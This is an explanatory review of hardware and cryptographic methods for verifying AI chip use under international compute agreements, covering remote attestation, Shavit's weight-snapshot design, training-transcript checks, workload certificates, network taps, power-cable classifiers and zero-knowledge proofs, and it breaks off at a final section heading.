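# Trusted hardware for verifying AI compute use under international agreements

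## What a compute agreement must check and what attestation can prove

Compute verification means checking how a company or a state uses its AI chips, the specialised data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. Most proposals are meant to let states that distrust each other agree on limits to AI development and check whether the limits hold. The field is young and consists mainly of designs and feasibility studies, with few experiments. Much of it builds on the ability some chips already have to sign a statement about the software they have loaded.

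Suppose two rival states agree that neither will carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP without the other's approval. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it performs well on example data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they reach the limit in about 29 days. Both states know that either would gain from a secret run while the other held back. Yet neither will let the other's engineers read everything in its data centres, because a rival would want to steal its models, data and training methods.

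*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in April that international proposals for agreements on AI compute were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Domestic law offers little to build on. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' self-reported figures. The subject became more pressing on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model. The same day, The Next Web reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Neither the delay nor the proposal commits any state to act.

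### Why chips, and why a view from outside is not enough

The main reason to monitor chips is that they are physical. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a disk, but a frontier training run needs thousands of costly processors in large buildings that use a lot of power. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so tracking them would require the cooperation of few firms. Electricity use also leaves a physical trail, but electricity has too many other uses to be as useful a signal.

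This approach does not cover small training runs or anything that happens after training. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without anyone noticing. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, was the first paper to set out a full technical design. Shavit accepts both gaps and focuses on how the largest models are trained.

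Locating a data centre does not show what it is used for. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Satellite images therefore cannot tell them apart. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and found no published error rates for attempts to do so. Classifiers that also use network traffic and chip activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but in cooperative cloud settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that the data centre trains AI models, which its owner probably already admits, and not whether that training complies with the agreement.

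### Four questions for the Verifier

The literature borrows two terms from computer security. The Prover is the company or state that must show it is following the rules, and the Verifier is the rival state or international body that checks. Shavit assumes the Prover is a "covert adversary", which may want to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

A high enough chance of discovery will deter a covert adversary, so the Verifier can inspect a random sample of the Prover's chips and does not need to make cheating impossible. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty about American ones. A covert adversary may still be very capable, so Shavit asks that the system withstand government hackers who attack hardware, software and supply chains.

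What exactly would the Verifier have to find out? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study that draws on published work and 18 expert interviews, start from confidential declarations in which the Prover lists its large clusters and what it does with them. They then divide the task into four questions:

1. Are the declared jobs what the Prover says they are?
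2. Do the models, data and code in those jobs meet the rules? A Prover might honestly declare a job whose training data contains prohibited biological sequences.
3. Do the declared jobs account for all the large-scale work that the known data centres did?
4. Are there hidden clusters of chips, either inside known data centres or somewhere else?

If all four answers are satisfactory, compliance follows, because every large use of chips has been declared and obeys the rule. A large use means thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

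A Prover intent on cheating will choose the route where discovery is least likely, so the chance of catching it is roughly the smallest of the four checks' chances, P ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄). With chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the regime catches about one violation in five, and raising the 0.9s to 0.99 does not improve that. The formula does not hold if the Prover splits a violation into small parts across several routes, such as some spare hours in known data centres and a modest hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as halving the size at which a use counts as large in each check.

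### One attestation, from the factory to the Verifier

Attestation relies on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of software that changes if the software changes. A digital signature is made with a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Secure boot uses signatures to ensure that a chip starts only with firmware (its lowest-level software) signed by an approved key. The chip's maker normally approves the key. Firmware can constrain what a chip does for as long as it runs, so whoever controls the firmware can potentially control all the software above it. All of this depends on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys.

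Nvidia says its H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. The company has published little about how the feature works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and checking what they saw against Nvidia's patents.

The sequence begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses on each chip. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate, a signed document that ties the key to a genuine Nvidia product.

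When the chip powers on, code in permanent memory checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next in the same way. The chip also takes measurements, which are hashes of the components it has loaded. It combines the fused secret with certain firmware measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key pair, for signing reports, so a chip with altered firmware would derive different keys. The fused key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

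A program acting for the Verifier then collects the five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root with its own copy in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one. It tests each signature and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate. Next it requests the attestation report. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the report includes a nonce, a fresh number that stops a Prover from replaying an earlier good result. The report also holds 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component. The program verifies the report's signature and compares these hashes with Nvidia's signed list of acceptable ones. Any mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

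If everything matches, the Verifier knows that a genuine H100 has the expected firmware, driver version and settings. The H100's report does not cover the training program. To check that, the Verifier also needs a signed measurement from the computer's main processor. An H100 in this mode works only with a processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the complete check on Nvidia's next generation of chips. The processor signs a measurement of the virtual machine's software taken at launch, the AI chip signs its own report, and the remote party examines both.

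This whole exchange is remote attestation: signed evidence, checkable from afar, of which firmware and software a machine has loaded.

### Confidential computing and the body that defines it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area, such as the one a confidential virtual machine provides. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) gives the usual definition, under which a TEE provides some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside it or alter the code. Confidential computing protects data while a processor is using it by doing the work inside an attested, hardware-based TEE. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or on a network, but not during processing.

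The Confidential Computing Consortium is a project community at the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software. It brings together chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, hosts their shared code and leaves formal standards to other bodies. It has had both Chinese and American companies as members from the beginning. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists Alibaba and Huawei as founding members alongside Google Cloud, Intel and Microsoft.

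The Confidential Computing Consortium is not an arms-control body, and its main statements of 2026 take no position on treaties. Its *Welcome to the July 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists its priorities as AI agents, digital sovereignty, regulators and standards bodies, and education and research. Its February response to a British government consultation on AI infrastructure discussed protecting models and data from theft (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026). Its closest comment on the subject came before its June summit, when its executive director mentioned a San Francisco workshop on verifying AI development and said that confidential computing could help with auditing (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026). The threat model also suggests a focus other than treaties, since its goal is to make attacks uneconomic and, according to the 2022 analysis, nation states may weigh the costs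 differently.

TEEs could still help a treaty by letting the Verifier test the Prover's model without either party seeing the other's secrets. The Prover would load an encrypted model into the TEE, the Verifier would load encrypted tests, and a program that both had read beforehand would run the tests and release only the result. Baker and colleagues cite a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot involved willing partners, however, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that such confidentiality would hold against every state.

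### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A Verifier with a valid attestation in hand might be tempted to believe any of the following:

- This chip loaded this software.
- This job obeyed the rule.
- No other job broke the rule.

Attestation directly supports only the statement about loaded software, and only as of the moment when the chip produced the evidence.

Whether the job obeyed the rule depends on what the software does. As Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, users who have proof that a service runs unaltered code must still work out whether that code protects their data or keeps all of it. The problem is worse for training, because a general-purpose training program has the same hash at launch whether it goes on to run for a day or a year, on permitted or forbidden data. The two states could agree on a program that counts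 its own operations and stops at the limit, but the Verifier would then have to read that program closely and be confident that it contained no exploitable flaw.

It is even harder to prove that no other job broke the rule. Suppose a state declares a cluster of 100,000 chips. The Verifier challenges every chip and finds that every signature is valid, every hash is on the list, and the job is a permitted model well under 10²⁶ FLOP. The same state has 50,000 undeclared chips in another province, and at the speed assumed earlier, they pass the limit in 58 days. Every attestation the Verifier received was true, but it did not know about the second cluster and so never challenged it. Better cryptography on the declared chips would not have revealed the undeclared ones.

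The Prover may not need a second cluster to do undeclared work. The host machine can switch an H100's confidential-computing mode on and off by command, so a declared chip could attest truthfully in the morning and do undeclared work with the mode off in the afternoon. The Verifier has to account for the chip's time as well as its software to rule this out. Ruling out a hidden cluster requires knowing where the chips are, which depends on supply-chain tracking and inspections.

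Attestation can still contribute to these larger claims if the parties choose the attested software to support them. Shavit's proposal does this by requiring every known chip to prove that it runs firmware that occasionally saves a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Inspectors can later compare those copies with the Prover's account of what it trained.

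## Shavit's design: snapshots, inspections and training records

Shavit's proposal has four parts. Chips keep hashes of the weights in their memory, inspectors read those hashes, the Prover supplies training records that explain them, and inspectors use a directory of chip owners to learn which chips exist. If one part fails, the other three provide little evidence. The paper presents a high-level design and a list of problems to solve rather than a working system.

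### From a chip's memory to a training record

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the training program splits the weights among many chips and updates every part at each step. Under the proposal, signed firmware on each chip interrupts the work at random moments. It copies the chip's part of the weights to the Prover's own storage as a "weight snapshot" and computes a hash of the snapshot. The firmware then either stores the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the Verifier trusts, in which case the chip cannot resume until the server acknowledges receipt. The timing has to be random because a Prover that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot.

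The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but the Prover cannot later find different weights that match it. Secure boot should stop the Prover from loading firmware that keeps no log. Shavit describes two ways the Prover could get around this protection. It could reinstall an older signed version that lacks logging, so chips need a mechanism to block old versions. It could also delay the update until shortly before an inspection, so chips may have to attest earlier that they have installed it.

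A Prover that has the chips in its own building may still defeat these protections, so the second link is physical inspection. The Verifier picks chips at random from the directory. Inspectors either visit the data centre or receive the servers at a neutral site, after the Prover has removed the storage drives. They check each chip's serial number, then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The serial number check also shows that the Prover has not secretly sold the chip.

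Inspectors cannot tell from a hash what the chip was doing, so the Prover must supply a training transcript for each hash. The transcript contains the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model's weights). Small runs need transcripts too, because inspectors cannot tell the size of a run from one chip's share of the weights.

The Prover first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The Verifier chooses which segments to check, and the two sides check them on a "trusted cluster", a small, isolated set of computers that both accept. The Prover loads the real data there, and the cluster confirms that the data match the hashes. It then re-runs the chosen steps from one checkpoint and compares the result with the weights the chip logged. Only "passed" or "failed" leaves the cluster. The Verifier can also use the cluster to test compliance with the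 rule, for example by running the finished model on an agreed benchmark. Shavit suggests that a third party or both sides jointly could oversee the cluster, and that each type of chip may need its own cluster.

The fourth link is the directory, a record of AI chips and who owns them. An international body would count the chips as they leave the factory, track them through packaging and record each owner. If chips disappeared on the way, the last holder would have to account for them. Counting new chips looked feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

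Chips already sold are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. A directory started today would have gaps until states found the missing chips.

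### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier needs to find only one chip that logged a snapshot during a forbidden run. Shavit gives the number of inspections as:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · Tₘ / T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each inspection period.
- p is the chance of catching the run that the Verifier wants.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
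- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- Tₘ is the length of an inspection period in days.

A run of H FLOP over T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). The chance that it saved at least one snapshot during the inspection period is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ). Multiplying these probabilities gives q, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The chance that n inspections all find nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the fraction in square brackets. Multiplying by Tₘ/T spreads those inspections over the length of the run.

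One of Shavit's examples is Chinchilla-280B, a projected training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Prover owns 100,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. Finishing the run in a year takes 314 of these chips. Each chip saves a snapshot every 10 days on average, so about 95% of the 314 will have saved one in any 30-day period. One inspection therefore succeeds with probability 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.003. For a 90% chance of success, the Verifier needs 771 inspections a year, or about 63 every 30 days.

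The caption to these examples gives T as 30 days, but the numbers fit an inspection period of 30 days and a run of 365 days. The error makes little difference, because a 30-day run would require 758 inspections a year. Shavit shows more generally that a Prover that uses fewer chips for up to 100 times as long cuts the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the inspectors get more rounds. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

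Several companies could also pool their chips, each contributing too few for inspectors to notice. To rule this out, the Verifier has to treat all the world's chips as one stock. The following calculation, which is not Shavit's, treats all 20.2 million chips as H100s and keeps the other values the same. A year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 3,170 chips, so one inspection succeeds with probability 0.00015, and the Verifier needs about 15,400 inspections a year. Faster chips would raise that number, since a cheater would need fewer of them. But the formula assumes that chips always run at full speed. At the more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second used earlier for the 29-day run, about 6,200 inspections a year would be enough.

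Shavit's own worldwide estimate is much higher because it is for detecting a run a tenth of that size, about 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the run's end. That would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the rate of 1,000 a year is a guess, and nobody knows how long a convincing search for tampering would take.

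These figures cover only runs of at least 2H. Only snapshots taken after the first H FLOP can show a violation, because until then the Prover could still have stopped before reaching the limit. The formula assumes another H FLOP in which to collect those snapshots. To catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the Verifier must therefore set H at half that, which doubles the 15,400 inspections to about 30,900. Shavit argues that missing a violation of less than twice the limit may not matter much, since a model's error falls at best logarithmically as compute grows.

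Snapshots also slow down training, because chips training a model together often have to wait for each other when one pauses. At 0.1 snapshots a day, each chip pauses once every ten days, so in a run on 100,000 chips one of them would pause about every nine seconds. Shavit accepts that this could be expensive and wants snapshots to be as rare as the formula allows.

### Why a genuine record is hard to prove

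The design depends on the Verifier being able to tell a real transcript from a fake one. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method it builds on, which was meant for settling who owns a model. The trainer keeps checkpoints and a record of the order of the data. A verifier re-runs a few segments of the training and checks that each ends close to the next checkpoint. The verifier doesn't require an exact match, because small hardware differences make even honest re-runs diverge. A thief who has only the final weights and the unordered data must fabricate a series of checkpoints leading to those weights, which ideally takes more computation than training a model honestly. Other researchers later found ways to fake such records.

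Shavit defines a harder problem, Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A solution has two parts: rules for how the Prover trains and reports, and a test for the Verifier. The test must accept honest transcripts with high probability and use at most a set amount of computing time, J. It must also resist any method that takes less than time F to produce a transcript with substantially different data or settings. A useful scheme would have a small J and a very large F.

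Unlike the thief in an ownership dispute, a Prover hiding a forbidden run knows how the model was trained, because it carried out the run. It can therefore alter the true record instead of inventing one. It may also be willing to spend more than the run cost. A thief with that much money could simply train a model, but a state might pay double to keep a forbidden model secret.

The Prover might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, so that none exceeds the limit. The agreement can easily prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number, called a seed.

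Committing to the data in advance would block more forgeries. Before training starts, the chip would log a hash of the settings and the ordered data. The Prover would not yet know what the weights will be at a snapshot, so it could not construct a false dataset that leads to them.

This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. Those attempts do not exist when the run begins, so the Prover cannot commit to them. Shavit left this problem open.

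### Experiments with false records

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested practical defences in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion weights.

Their main discovery was that a model briefly memorizes the data it was just trained on. They measured this by subtracting the model's error on a given training example from its average error on text it was not trained on. On average, the difference peaked at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on the example and then faded. A Verifier can therefore check whether each checkpoint has memorized the data that the Prover says came just before it.

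Choi and colleagues also used hashes of the training data to derive the seed for the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of an example produces an entirely different order, so the Prover cannot replace the dataset afterwards without detection. They then tested four kinds of false record.

| False record | What the Prover does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights and no memory of earlier data |
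| Interpolation | Fills that jump with blends of two checkpoints | The blends lack the usual memory of recent data |
| Subtraction | Claims to have used more data than it did | Weak memory of the skipped data, confirmed by re-running |
| Addition | Trains on extra, undeclared data | Re-running the segment; the memory test misses it |

The new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training when the Verifier samples 1% of the data. Re-running segments takes additional compute, and it is the only reliable way to confirm that the Prover added data. If the Prover adds a modest amount of data to a few segments, the Verifier will probably re-run other segments and miss it.

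How serious that is depends on the rule. A Prover that breaks a compute limit by a wide margin has to hide a large amount of work, and if it spreads that work through the run, a few random re-runs should find some of it. A ban on certain biological data is much harder to check, since a small addition might violate it. The tests also gave the Verifier full access to the data and weights. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning.

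### Progress since 2023

Baker and colleagues point out that compute accounting would make the problem easier. If the Verifier knows how the Prover used nearly all its chips, the Prover has little computing power left for making fakes, which puts it closer to the position of the thief in an ownership dispute. They also describe an attack in which the training code copies precomputed weights hidden in the "data" and still reproduces every checkpoint perfectly. To prevent this, they propose making the Prover divide its code into the standard steps of training, so that the Verifier can test each step separately.

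*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. Its method records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random sample of updates. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, replaying 1% of updates caught nearly all substitutions, additions and removals of data large enough to poison a model, including additions that the memory test misses. The method lengthened training by at most 19% in the main test on the largest model.

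Liu and Sharma wanted to make published research trustworthy. The fast version of their method relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but it is a weak basis for a treaty, because a state could assign a whole team to breaking the program.

Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Shavit dismissed them as too slow for training models with billions of weights, and Baker and colleagues later reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that random sampling could reduce the Prover's training overhead to between 2% and 10%. The Prover would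 commit to hashes of intermediate results during training and later prove that randomly chosen operations were correct. Their design has not been built and has thirteen open problems, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, makes isolated computers like Shavit's trusted cluster its first choice and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature.

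Proofs of a narrower claim already exist and take less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a finished model performs on tests that an auditor chooses, and took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. By design, it does not cover the training history, so it cannot show how much compute was used to train the model.

Reinforcement learning has only partial solutions. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system in which outside contributors generate attempts for a model to learn from. Short fingerprints of the model's internal activity show which checkpoint produced each attempt. This could help a Verifier confirm where the data came from, but it would not show that the Prover had chosen the tasks and scores honestly. Hashing the whole record does not solve this either. *Auditability Is Not One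 Property* (2026) notes that hashes show that nobody changed a record later, even if the record was false to begin with.

### Conceded limits and ageing assumptions

Shavit also concedes that the design cannot cover every chip. By 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. A secret training run can escape notice if it is small enough to fit on these chips. Shavit expected them to matter less as newer chips overtook them. But the stock of chips has grown quickly. A 2023 projection put it at ten million several years later, more than five times the 2022 stock, and the current count is twice the projected number. Any chip that cannot receive the snapshot firmware adds to the unmonitored supply.

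Non-AI work causes a bigger problem, because AI chips also run climate models and other simulations, which have no model weights to save. Until someone finds a reliable way to tell such work from training, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover agrees to have monitored. Even a small exemption would be dangerous, because one per cent of today's stock is 202,000 chips, more than 60 times the number needed for a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other kinds of processor, or saving a simulation's state at intervals and re-running parts of it, much as a Verifier would with training.

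The growth of reinforcement learning has made committing to data a more pressing problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large existing dataset, still uses more compute than any other stage of training. Data commitments work well for pre-training. But they also say that the abilities of the best models increasingly depend on reinforcement learning, which their own blueprint does not yet cover. A regime that could check only pre-training would miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

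The directory and the snapshots work wherever the chips are, so spreading training over many sites does not by itself defeat the design. The design also assumes that large runs need data-centre chips with very fast connections, and this assumption is weaker. In 2023 Shavit already saw signs that developers could train on consumer chips with slower connections, though training would be substantially slower and more expensive. Reinforcement learning could make this easier, because generating attempts requires much less communication between chips than updating the weights does. The distributed system with outside contributors used models of only 7 billion weights, so it does not show that a frontier run could work this way. If one could, part of the work might move to consumer chips, which the directory would not list.

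## Later designs for checking declared work and finding undeclared work

Shavit's snapshots record a chip's memory at random moments, and the Prover has to explain them afterwards. Later designs try to account for everything the chips do. This takes two kinds of evidence, and a design can supply one without the other. Evidence of accuracy shows that the chips did the job the Prover declared. Evidence of completeness shows that the Prover declared every job, whether it ran on chips the Verifier knows about or on hidden ones.

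### Certificates signed by the chip

Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a "workload certificate" for each job, a statement of the code, data and model that went into it. The Prover first declares the job. Secure boot has already ensured that the chip runs approved system software (its firmware and operating system), which can access the chip's memory and the programs it executes. This software checks that the code, model and data in use match the declared ones, then signs the result with a private key that the Prover cannot read. A certificate might tie a finished model to the code and data that produced it, or a piece of text to the model and prompt behind it.

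The check before the signature is the hard part. Because weights and data are only numbers in memory, a Prover could disguise them so that the software certifies the wrong ones, which would put a genuine signature on a false statement. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, and the open-source version they cite is limited.

Accurate certificates do not give completeness if the Prover can run a forbidden job and discard its certificate. A simple remedy is for the chip to number each certificate, using a counter in memory that the Prover cannot reset. If the Verifier receives numbers 57 and 59 but not 58, it knows that a certificate is missing. But the Prover could stop the counter by switching off the certifying software, so Baker and colleagues' outline relies on permanently enabled secure boot.

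Compute accounting looks for undeclared work by comparing the declared work with the total that the chips could have done. In a hypothetical example, a Prover has 100,000 chips, which provide 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. It declares 1.8 million chip-days of training, 750,000 of serving users, and 150,000 of idle time and repairs, for a total of 2.7 million. The missing 300,000 chip-days are equivalent to 10,000 chips working all month. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip assumed earlier, those chips could do about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a Prover with the same gap every month could reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in the tenth month.

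A more careful Prover would leave no gap. It would exaggerate how long its declared jobs took and do the hidden work in the extra time. The Verifier therefore needs its own estimate of how long each job should take, and it also needs to check declared idle time. If it can estimate the training job only to within 10%, the Prover could hide 180,000 chip-days of work a month, enough to pass the limit in a little over 16 months.

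Expiring licences penalise the Prover for missing certificates. Each chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives a signed confirmation, which the Verifier issues only after receiving satisfactory certificates. This would work even on chips that the Verifier has never located, because a hidden cluster would soon become useless. It would not work on chips made without the feature, and it requires chips that resist tampering, which are much harder to engineer than chips that only show traces of it.

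Licences are also hard to accept politically, because the Verifier could refuse to grant them, and few states would let a rival shut down their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also describe a milder version in which a few of the Prover's own chips grant the licences. The Verifier would monitor all communication with those chips, so it would learn of every licence, but it could not veto any.

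### Devices outside the chip

Certificates, counters and licences all depend on a chip's security holding against its owner. The same chip also does the work and checks it, so fixing a security flaw may mean delaying or replacing the whole processor. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate device avoids this. It reads signals that any working chip produces, such as traffic on a network cable or current in a power cable, so states could fit it to chips that have no security features.

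A network tap copies some of the data passing between chips, servers or racks. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so this traffic is a detailed record of the job. Secured computers compare a random sample of it with what the declared job should have produced. A mismatch suggests that the declaration is inaccurate, and traffic that no declared job explains suggests that it is incomplete. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses taps as the default source of evidence in its design. The design separates collecting evidence from evaluating it, so the devices in the data centre can be simple, and isolated computers later check random samples from records fixed in advance.

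A tap placed between racks misses work that stays inside a rack. More fundamentally, researchers have not yet worked out how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are related to the network tap but more ambitious. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed pairing AI chips with a separate processor that monitors their use, inside an enclosure that protects against tampering. All sides could inspect the processor's design and update the rules it checks. Earlier versions of the proposal emphasised enforcement, with servers that would block work that broke the rules. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest kinds of tap need redesigned hardware around the chip, so not every version would be easy to add to an existing data centre.

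The Prover also has reason to distrust a tap, because it handles data a spy would want. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, open design. The Prover would scan the devices, take some apart, and physically limit what they can send out. The Verifier would put them in tamper-evident cases and inspect a random sample.

Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. They can reveal undeclared work when a declared job runs more slowly than it should, the chips draw more power than the job needs, or the signal has the wrong pattern. This helps check that declarations are complete, but the Verifier would still have to re-run parts of the job to check that they are accurate, because a power reading does not identify the data or the exact model. Sensors also carry some risk of leaks, because attackers have used such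 signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

### What a power cable reveals

Chips report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads those figures and could invent them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped an external probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

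They then disguised training as inference in four ways, a kind of test that Ansari had found missing in April. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a special rule raised that figure to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even a Prover that evaded detection would train much more slowly.

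The weak result shows why it is hard to train a classifier to recognize cheating. The Verifier has to think of each method first. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and divided the recording into five-second windows. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

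These results are strong, but the test was very small. Kimpson used one chip and one model with 168 million weights, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The detector raised no alarm while the chip was serving the model, but the chip did so for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a true rate of six false alarms an hour. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. A Verifier could monitor a sample of chips to keep the number manageable. Each alarm would still need investigating, because it means only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless simulation.

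The recording of permitted work is the weakest point, because inspectors have to make it on the Prover's own chips. When Kimpson included training in that recording, the detector could miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work, so the Verifier would have had no sign that it had failed. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording and later run known training to check that the alarm goes off. This known training has to resemble the work a Prover might hide, since a corrupted detector sometimes still flagged obvious training. The recording should also cover several days, because in an exploratory test, a detector that relied on a recording from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

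### Proof without a trusted chip

Cryptographic proofs do not depend on the chip's security or on a sensor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) describes a system called FlashProve. An AI provider first commits to a particular model and can then prove that this model produced a given response. The proof is a zkSNARK, a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof. Stealing a key from a chip would not help a Prover forge a proof. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

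The overhead of these proofs is still high, at 70 to 95 times for FlashProve, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only some of their weights for each piece of text.) But a Verifier would not need a proof of every response. If the Prover committed to all its responses and the Verifier then picked one in a thousand at random for proof, the average overhead would be between 7% and 9.5%.

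Re-running the sampled responses on a trusted cluster would take much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The Verifier can reproduce inference bit for bit if it knows the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip handled together. But the Prover would have to load its weights onto that cluster, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would let it keep them private.

FlashProve provides accuracy for inference and no completeness, since a Prover would simply not prove its hidden work. The main designs compare as follows.

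| Design | Accuracy | Completeness on known chips | What the Verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Yes | Only if the Prover cannot withhold them | The Prover's chips |
| Network taps | Yes, if the traffic analysis works | Yes, for work that crosses a tap | The taps and the computers that analyse their records |
| Analogue sensors | Little, without re-running | Yes, within the margin of error | The sensors and the recording of permitted work |
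| Cryptographic proofs | Yes | No | The mathematics and the proof-checking software |

### Verifying inference first, or training too

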